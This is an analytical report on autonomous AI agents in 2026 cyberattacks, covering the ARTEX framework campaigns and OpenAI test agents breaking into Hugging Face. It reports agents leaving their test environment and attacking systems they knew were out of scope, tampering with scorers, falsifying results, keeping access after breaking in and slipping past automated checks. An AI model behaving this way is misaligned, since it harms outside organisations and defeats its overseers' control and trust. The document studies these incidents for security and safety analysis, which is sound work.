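Outsiders had only one company's account of GTG-1002. In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, several companies each saw part of a wave of attacks that used the same agent framework, ARTEX. They had logs from victims, files from attackers' servers and notes written by the agents. This evidence confirms that break-ins took place, but ARTEX works with almost any model, which complicates any claim about "the model".

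### A framework without a model

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, in an alert on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the GitHub user Autumn-27 released it for free in July, and attackers have used it since at least August. Operators connect ARTEX to an outside model, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, because it has none of its own.

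@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026) explains ARTEX's design, drawing on an analysis Microsoft published on 25 November. The operator defines the targets, and a model turns the goal into objectives that the system can check. A planner agent reads a shared record of the machines and weaknesses found so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with ordinary testing tools and add what they learn to the record. Each addition prompts the planner to choose the next step, until the agents reach the goal or a set limit. A reporter agent then writes up the results. The shared record helps with the memory problem of long operations.

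When an account with one model provider reaches its usage limit, ARTEX can switch to another account or provider. A single intrusion may therefore involve several models, and none of their developers would have the whole record. Anthropic could reconstruct GTG-1002's campaign because the group did so much of its work through Claude, but a developer whose model was used in an ARTEX attack might see only a few harmless-looking requests. Banning the account might interrupt the attack only briefly.

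According to the FBI's alert, Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models being capable and cheap, and showing no observable guardrails when attackers presented their requests as penetration testing. So the attackers mostly did not use the models with the highest test scores. The sample may be skewed, though, because investigators can examine careless operators' installations more easily than those of a disciplined spy agency.

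Operators can swap the model, so a good result for one combination of model and framework doesn't carry over to another. Developers can't withdraw a framework once it has spread. Autumn-27 took the original code offline on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

### What each investigator could see

Most public evidence about these attacks comes from six organizations that each saw a different part: Microsoft, Amazon, the FBI, the security companies Huntress and CrowdStrike, and one victim, the American software company ConnectWise.

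| Investigator | Where the evidence came from | What was out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sign-in and activity logs from its cloud customers | Most of what the operators told their agents |
| Huntress | Logs from customers' Microsoft 365 systems | Victims whose logs it didn't have |
| ConnectWise | Its own systems | Its customers' systems |
| Amazon | Records that agents sent to its decoys, and an attacker's unprotected server | Whether attacks elsewhere had succeeded |
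| CrowdStrike | Not explained in press accounts of its figures | Unknown |
| FBI | Attackers' ARTEX installations and other organisations' findings | A total number of victims |

The FBI's alert overlaps with the other sources. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) attributes the alert's findings about models to security researchers. It also attributes to Microsoft's data the claim that some intruders gained privileged (administrator-like) access in under three hours. If so, an article that cites both Microsoft and the FBI for the three-hour figure cites the same measurement twice. The figure describes only some of the intrusions, so it isn't a typical time.

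### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise break-in

The best-documented case began in October 2026, when attackers stole a credential that ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service used to sign in. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. The backup service copies email and files from Microsoft 365 and needs wide access to each customer's tenant, the customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The stolen credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers stole it.

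Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants and later found activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). In one tenant, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator rights and added passwords to two other applications. Those passwords would have worked until 2028, so the intruder could have returned after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential. This is an example of what ATT&CK calls persistence, carried out on a real victim's system.

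On 21 October, Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes ConnectWise as accepting the attribution, based partly on intelligence from Microsoft. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the attribution.

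The break-in deserves the highest of the four evidence grades because Huntress, Microsoft and ConnectWise all had records of it. The claim that AI agents ran it has weaker support, mainly from Microsoft's investigation. A second account would help, because the sweep Huntress observed didn't require a model to decide anything. The attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to Huntress like "a script working from a target list", according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. An agent can write and start such a script, so Huntress's observation is compatible with Microsoft's account.

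Storm-0940 also tried password spraying, or trying likely passwords on many accounts. From 10 to 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts in eight organisations, with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from this campaign. Although the spraying was the most quoted part of the group's activity, the group got into ConnectWise's customers with a stolen credential.

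### How 2,250 attempts became 2,250 breaches

Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". The Vanguard USA points out that CyberScoop quoted the company the same day as saying "to reach" that many. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) stated in its headline that the hackers had used AI to breach more than 2,250 companies.

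Reports on the FBI's alert disagreed about what the FBI had claimed. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also described access. But NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) and Soha described attempted sign-ins. The FBI may have revised the alert, or reporters may have paraphrased the same text differently. The FBI's statement of 17 November, quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), clarifies that it meant "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

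The table puts the figure next to the other counts.

| Count | What it measures | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Tenants where the attackers tried to sign in | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Huntress |
| More than 300 | Successful sign-ins | Huntress |
| 162 | Tenants with a confirmed unauthorised sign-in | Huntress |

Treating 2,250 as the number of breaches overstates the confirmed count almost fourteenfold. The confirmed count is a minimum, because Huntress warned that the credential could work in tenants it had not checked. It's also unclear whether the 300 successes happened in 300 different tenants. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers saw or took a customer's data.

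The speed often quoted with that figure is also doubtful. Microsoft gave a rate of 2,900 attempts per minute for the 2,250 tenants, the same as the peak rate of the unsuccessful password spraying. At that rate, trying every tenant once would take about 47 seconds in total. Yet Tom's Hardware reports a burst of more than 200 sign-ins with the stolen credentials in just under four minutes, or roughly 50 per minute, and Huntress saw gaps of a few seconds between tenants. The rate of 2,900 per minute therefore seems to describe the password spraying.

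### What Amazon's decoys and an open server revealed

Microsoft and Huntress mostly saw the effects of an attack, while Amazon also saw instructions. Amazon runs MadPot, a network of decoys that imitate popular targets. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests to decoys posing as services that give access to language models. The agents presumably mistook the decoys for models they could use at someone else's expense. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the requests contained the agents' working memory.

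These records help show who chose the targets. In one campaign, the operators told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries and to prefer companies' live websites to personal projects. They also set limits, such as excluding targets in mainland China and government domains. Within those limits, the agents looked for vulnerable systems themselves.

The largest campaign stole API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid service. The agents tested and pooled the keys, then used them to pay for the model requests needed for further thefts. This is evidence about the criterion of own means, and it resembles what IAPS expected of a highly autonomous system, which was that it would rely on stolen accounts. But people had set up the operation, and the keys paid only for the models. Amazon's findings don't show that the agents could have replaced their servers or continued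 without their operators.

IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon could not verify the results that agents claimed on systems outside its view. An agent's notes can be wrong, as when Claude invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign. A decoy can prove that an agent sent a request and claimed to have stolen a company's key, but only that company or the key's issuer can confirm the theft.

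Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, citing the language of the instructions, time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. The tools are now weak evidence of a link to China, because other groups use them too. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven members of a local gang who had stolen about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX.

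Another Amazon decoy, which offered tools with no public documentation, provided better evidence of autonomy. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, the attacker correctly used the one that gave out fake cloud credentials. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, set up a way to keep its access, and tried five methods of stealing the fake data, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026).

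Amazon argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script could have matched the speed but not used unfamiliar tools. This is stronger than Anthropic's argument from speed alone because it also addresses the possibility of a script. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy. A model might need that long to work out a new plan, but a person could also type a hint in that time. This leaves some doubt, and Amazon's "moderate confidence" seems about right.

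Amazon learned most about the division of work from a different framework, Cairn, because an attacker had left a Cairn server open to the internet. The server held about 48 hours of instructions and activity, starting on 8 September. The operator had given the agents lists of university addresses in East Asia and told them to gain control of the servers there. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the agents took about eleven minutes to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for medical imaging research. They took full control of the server running it in a later session. The operator then supplied a connection into the university's network and directed the agents to more machines.

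The program's developers released a fix after Amazon contacted them, so people outside Amazon have confirmed the flaw. This case is good evidence that agents can find a zero-day during a real attack. But the eleven minutes are again the best result. In another attempt, the agents worked on a database for about 16 hours and took 148 actions without gaining control of it. They also tried more than 30,000 combinations of login details on a university's graphics server without getting in.

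### Vapor Panda and the Korean banks

Reports of CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, don't yet establish the group's success rate. iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, citing CrowdStrike, reports that about 140 targets were breached in 11 days. iAfrica's minimum figures give a success rate of 4.5%. If the 140 targets were organisations in the same campaign, the rate could be as high as 70%.

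The difference may come from how CrowdStrike or the reporters defined a target. One organisation can have dozens of servers, so 140 compromised machines could belong to nine organisations. "At least nine" also means there could be more. Until somebody publishes both counts with their definitions, nine is the safer figure for confirmed victims.

CrowdStrike also examined attacks on South Korean banks, and judged that the suspect was probably based in China and had used ARTEX with Claude Code. According to iAfrica, the attacks hit Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated. A large theft for money, however serious, doesn't show the long pursuit of one target that defines an APT.

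### Attacks with too little evidence to count

By late November, writers were linking ARTEX to many unexplained incidents. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* says that unidentified attackers who stole data from the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies "apparently" used ARTEX. It also says ARTEX was used in an attack that made the European Commission shut down two staff applications. The article gives no technical evidence for either claim, and it dates ARTEX's appearance to the summer of 2025, a year too early.

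An FBI official saw no apparent link between ARTEX and a series of disruptions in mid-November, including problems in the National Security Agency's internal network and a Microsoft Outlook outage, according to TRT Haber's *FBI*. The alert lists healthcare and government among the targeted sectors, but it doesn't name a hospital or government department that attackers are known to have breached with ARTEX.

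The same caution applies to the late-November attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Its timing, when warnings about AI-driven attacks were in the news, isn't evidence that an agent took part. Establishing that would require more specific evidence, such as the attacker's server, records from a model provider, or logs that match a known framework. Evidence of an agent would still not show who had sent it.

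The security company Dream has given a more detailed account of intrusions into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, describing four days of activity, up to eight agents and 85 accounts. Each number needs a definition before it can support a claim about APTs. The eight agents may be eight sessions of one model, and, as with the ConnectWise tenants, attacking 85 accounts is very different from controlling them. Four days would be short for an APT, unless the intruders kept their access afterwards. Without outside confirmation, Dream's account belongs in one of the two lower grades.

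### Model, framework or group

Storm-0940 shows why it matters whether we assess a group or its tools. SC Media's *Microsoft credentials pilfered by APT Storm via botnet spray-and-pray router attack* reported in 2024 that the group had been active since at least 2021, five years before ARTEX existed. At that time, it was guessing passwords through a network of thousands of hijacked routers and similar devices, which made the attempts hard to detect. The group had its long-term mission and resources before it adopted ARTEX.

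| Criterion | What investigators saw in these cases | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Cairn agents found a zero-day, while ARTEX attacks relied on known techniques | The model and framework together |
| Complete chain | In one case, an agent went from searching for exposed secrets to taking data in five minutes | The agents, in some attacks |
| Duration | Storm-0940 has operated since at least 2021 | The group |
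| Adaptation to defenders | Agents changed methods after failures, but the reports describe none that defenders removed and that came back | Not shown |
| Autonomy | Agents chose many steps, and operators set targets, limits and new directions | Shared |
| Own means | Stolen keys paid for model use | The agents in part, under their operators' orders |

The five-minute case comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). It's a complete attack chain only in a narrow sense, because the agent started with a secret left in public code. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a longer intrusion, which began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

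The framework can't be the APT because it has no mission of its own. Microsoft has seen at least six groups add ARTEX to their tools. One is Salt Typhoon, which had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024. If spies and a local criminal gang can both download the same framework, finding it in a network reveals little about the intruder. This also weakens the prediction, repeated in Anthropic's *attack navigator*, that frameworks will distinguish the most dangerous attackers. The prediction may hold for frameworks that groups build for themselves, but not for a popular free one.

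The model is an even less suitable unit, since the operator can replace it during an attack. A capable model and framework can let a weak group work on a larger scale. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI tools to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026). Amazon, which investigated, did not consider the attacker an APT. The attacker gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones, whereas an APT wants a particular victim.

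An established APT that adopts such a framework may become easier to catch. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of rapid, varied requests stand out in logs. The NCSC concluded that agent frameworks in general "trade stealth for speed". Microsoft's analysis also found that decoys and false signs of success work against ARTEX, in some cases because the agents stop when their goal appears to have been reached. A group that wants to read a ministry's email for years would have reason not to use such a tool on its most valuable targets, at least until a quieter one is available.

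## The Hugging Face intrusion, which no human ordered

In the ARTEX cases, people chose the victims or set the limits within which agents looked for them. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how to pass the test.

### From a test to a real company

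The test was ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI later used for Astra. In it, a model has to retrieve a secret text called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited with the flaw the model has to use. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test with their cyber filters switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

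*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that many agents, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal system. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

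The dates in the table come from Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June–5 July | Agents in an earlier run take administrative control of an internal OpenAI service and overload it, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents start a new message board, leave the test environment and take over an outside machine |
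| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details that somebody had exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents read files from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, and later run their own commands there |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrative access to parts of the company's infrastructure |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
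| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own tests and announces this |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from the first of these machines to administrative access in several groups of machines. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, the only customer content they read was five datasets, which seem to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length.

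The timeline also counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. This total includes preparations for the attack on Hugging Face, although news reports often use it to measure the attack itself. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before any agent had reached the production systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The total therefore shows how active the agents were but gives little indication of how far they got.

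### Why outsiders can check this case

Hugging Face published its first account five days before OpenAI admitted any involvement, so that account can't simply repeat OpenAI's. Hugging Face had its own platform's logs, and while stopping the intrusion it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine. OpenAI had records of what its agents read, wrote and did.

The two companies then found matching details in their records. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third party. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an intruder it had not yet identified. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same third-party account. Nobody has published a comparable match for GTG-1002.

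The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that the agents wrote down before acting. To check the transcripts' coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The claim that agents ran the attack without human direction is therefore based on the content of the sessions, whereas Anthropic and Amazon had to argue partly from speed.

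The investigation had limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues describe themselves. OpenAI defined the period, and the two sides agreed on the seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, which the investigators could not run. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. The investigators also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their wording, though they stand by their findings.

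People could not read so many transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The agents had also falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

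The intrusion merits the highest of the four evidence grades because the victim and the developer documented it separately. A lower grade, "shown by an outside tester", fits the agents' motives better, because outsiders examined them only in records that OpenAI supplied.

### Where the accounts differ

The two companies' accounts of the damage are more consistent than they look. Hugging Face reported that five datasets were accessed, while OpenAI lists private code, cloud credentials and access to Hugging Face's internal network. The five datasets are the customer content, and most of what OpenAI lists beyond them belonged to Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face also found no tampering in its published software. OpenAI agrees that no altered software reached users, but reports that agents changed a private code repository and proposed another change, which nobody merged. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging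 Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the lack of a tampered release doesn't prove the agents lacked write access.

There is also a smaller discrepancy in the number of credentials. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Wijk and colleagues describe two working credentials. Perhaps only two of the 14 were useful, but neither source explains the difference.

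OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August it said it had never intended to release it. The difference matters for judging whether customers would soon have had the same model. In any case, some related behaviour occurred in a model close to a product. On 19 July, a different internal model broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages.

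Several questions have no public answer. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The outside investigation did not cover anything after 13 July, or whether agents used the same message board to attack other targets.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed the test. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

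The agents searched Hugging Face for clues about how to disguise their cheating. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore thought a correct flag was useless unless they could make it look as if they had used the required flaw. They looked for ways to swap the target for an easier one, falsify the record of their work or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have had a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

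The two explanations overlap. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Nobody checked these classifications in detail, and the investigators call the boundary between the two motives ambiguous. Dubach reports that both companies later corrected their accounts and softened the wording about answer keys.

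Motive helps determine whether the intrusion counts as a "threat", because in Bejtlich's reading an APT has people behind it who were given a mission. Nobody at OpenAI had a mission against Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why the American authorities aren't charging OpenAI anyway, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

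The word "accident" describes OpenAI's part better than the agents' conduct, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). These objections rarely changed what the agents did. The classifier found three to six agents in the transcripts that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

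The intruder's motive made little difference to Hugging Face during the attack. The company could not have known that the intruder was interested in a test score, and it still had to close the flaws, rebuild machines, replace credentials and report a crime by an unknown intruder.

### Did the agents try to stay?

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent in the everyday sense, so that it would keep working on a difficult task. This kind of persistence can lead to long break-ins, but it isn't the same as keeping access to a machine or pursuing a victim over a long time.

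Much of what the agents tried to preserve was in their own working environment. OpenAI's systems sometimes reset the simulated computers in which the agents ran, which erased recent work. Agents saved notes and tools on the message board, rebuilt what they had lost and set up automatic monitoring to detect resets. They also tried to cause resets, hoping to get an easier target or erase evidence of cheating. All this helped them finish a task, so it is weak evidence that they had an interest in Hugging Face that would have outlasted the test.

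The agents did keep their access to Hugging Face open for repeated use. They installed a small program that regularly fetched new instructions, collected more credentials and connected their outside machine to the company's internal network. noze's chart of the company's timeline labels the last day "exfiltration, persistence and cleanup". An APT's operators would do much the same in their first days. But one of the main coordinating agents seems to have lost interest once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test targets. A spy who had just got into a ministry would be unlikely to lose interest so soon.

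The best evidence of lasting access comes from OpenAI's own systems. In June, an agent created a permanent user account on the internal service it had taken over. On 19 July, agents from the other internal model, running in a separate test, happened to find keys and code left over from the first attack and used them to regain administrative access. The access had thus lasted longer than the agents that first obtained it. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

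OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had started another by 8 July. The research model may have learned the habit in training, because OpenAI had trained it during a period when agents were using such boards. This is a simpler explanation than an APT-like return after an eviction, since it doesn't require the new agents to have remembered the old board or planned to restore it.

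It is less clear whether the agents adapted to Hugging Face's defenders. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever the defenders closed one path. But Wijk and colleagues report that when Hugging Face revoked the credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents waited for the service to recover, and one told the others that its line of work was dead. Both accounts may be accurate if the agent rebuilt its access before then. To settle the question, Hugging Face would have to publish when it took each countermeasure and what the agents did next.

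The defenders may also have put up little resistance at first. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face's announced improvements included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response was slower that weekend. The attack also weakened before anyone at Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including leading coordinators, stopped at once, probably because some process at OpenAI shut them down. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

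Long periods without intervention don't prove stealth either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. At Hugging Face, the agents used harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes and often tried to get past automatic checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

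### The case for and against calling it an APT

The intrusion arguably fits several parts of the NIST definition of an APT. The attackers were skilled and had the computing power of a leading AI company behind them. They picked a particular victim for a reason, gained footholds in its systems and took information out. They also had something like an organisation, in which coordinating agents assigned work, others specialised, and the group developed rules for who could change what. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. The group had about 700 participants, more than Mandiant's minimum estimate for APT1, though copies of one or two models are less varied than hundreds of people.

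The case against is stronger. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, compared with an average of almost a year for APT1. Their interest in the company depended on a test that would soon end. Neither Hugging Face's account nor OpenAI's describes the agents returning after Hugging Face removed them. The operation ran on OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI could end it by switching off the agents.

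| Criterion | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Agents found unknown flaws and broke into the live systems of a technology company | Met, by many agents working together |
| Complete chain | They went from a closed test environment to private data in another company's network | Met |
| Duration | They had access to Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Not met |
| Adaptation to defenders | They worked around obstacles, but the accounts conflict on how they responded to people, and none describes a return | Not shown |
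| Autonomy | People set the test but did not choose Hugging Face or direct the attack | Met |
| Own means | They used exposed credentials and other people's machines, while OpenAI supplied the models and computing power | Met only in small part |

This is an example of an autonomous intruder, one of the four meanings of the claim, and the best-documented one so far. Recorded Future's top rating for autonomy on its AIM3 scale fits this result. The agents' skill needs qualifying, since SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but not the techniques. As with APT1, the use of ordinary techniques is only weak evidence against the agents' capability.

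The result is also weak evidence of what the public versions of these models would do. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

### What a model can do and what it does unasked

Most of the evidence in earlier sections concerns capability, which is what a model can do when someone asks and gives it suitable tools. The Hugging Face case also concerns propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. A model that is able to break into a company may never do so unless told to, and a weaker one may often try and fail. Someone worried about spies using a model should look mainly at capability, because the spies will direct it. A developer that has to control its own agents needs to know both.

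An agent's propensity to attack depends heavily on its situation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, which is 7% or less if the total was at least 10,000. But among the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. An agent tested alone would never have seen the board, so a low attack rate in isolated tests may be a poor guide to what many copies do together.

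Other tests show that the behaviour isn't limited to one research model. AISI found that models cheat in cyber tests, and in about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than the intended target, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The article adds that AISI regards its counts of cheating as a lower bound. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

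Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents from their own testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In such a test, the testers tell a model to attack something and mistakenly leave a real system within its reach. If the model believes that system is part of the exercise, the break-in is evidence of capability and careless testing, but only weak evidence about propensity. At Hugging Face, by contrast, agents left the test environment by themselves and often wrote that their target was out of bounds. This distinction is imperfect, because OpenAI had also given its agents impossible tasks and a shared system through which they could meet. In both kinds of case, investigators can check the model's written reasoning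 for signs that it had noticed the target was real.

AISI has measured unsanctioned behaviour more directly. In 122 test runs with live internet access, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. The number of runs is the better measure because one bad decision can lead to several actions. Ten of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 15%. At that rate, about 800 of 10,000 runs would contain at least one such action. The rate is unlikely to be exactly the same on other tasks, but a developer that runs thousands of agents can't treat a rare behaviour as negligible.

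In a separate experiment, AISI checked whether models in a simulated environment would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people then install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were out of scope. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical, completed the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

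Astra, the newer model, completed the attack almost five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which could reflect greater skill, a greater tendency to try, or both. If both models had tried it in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, and the whole difference would come from capability. The whole difference would instead come from propensity if both models had succeeded every time they tried. Astra is much better at exploiting software, so skill probably accounts for part of the gap, and a count of attempted attacks would show how much.
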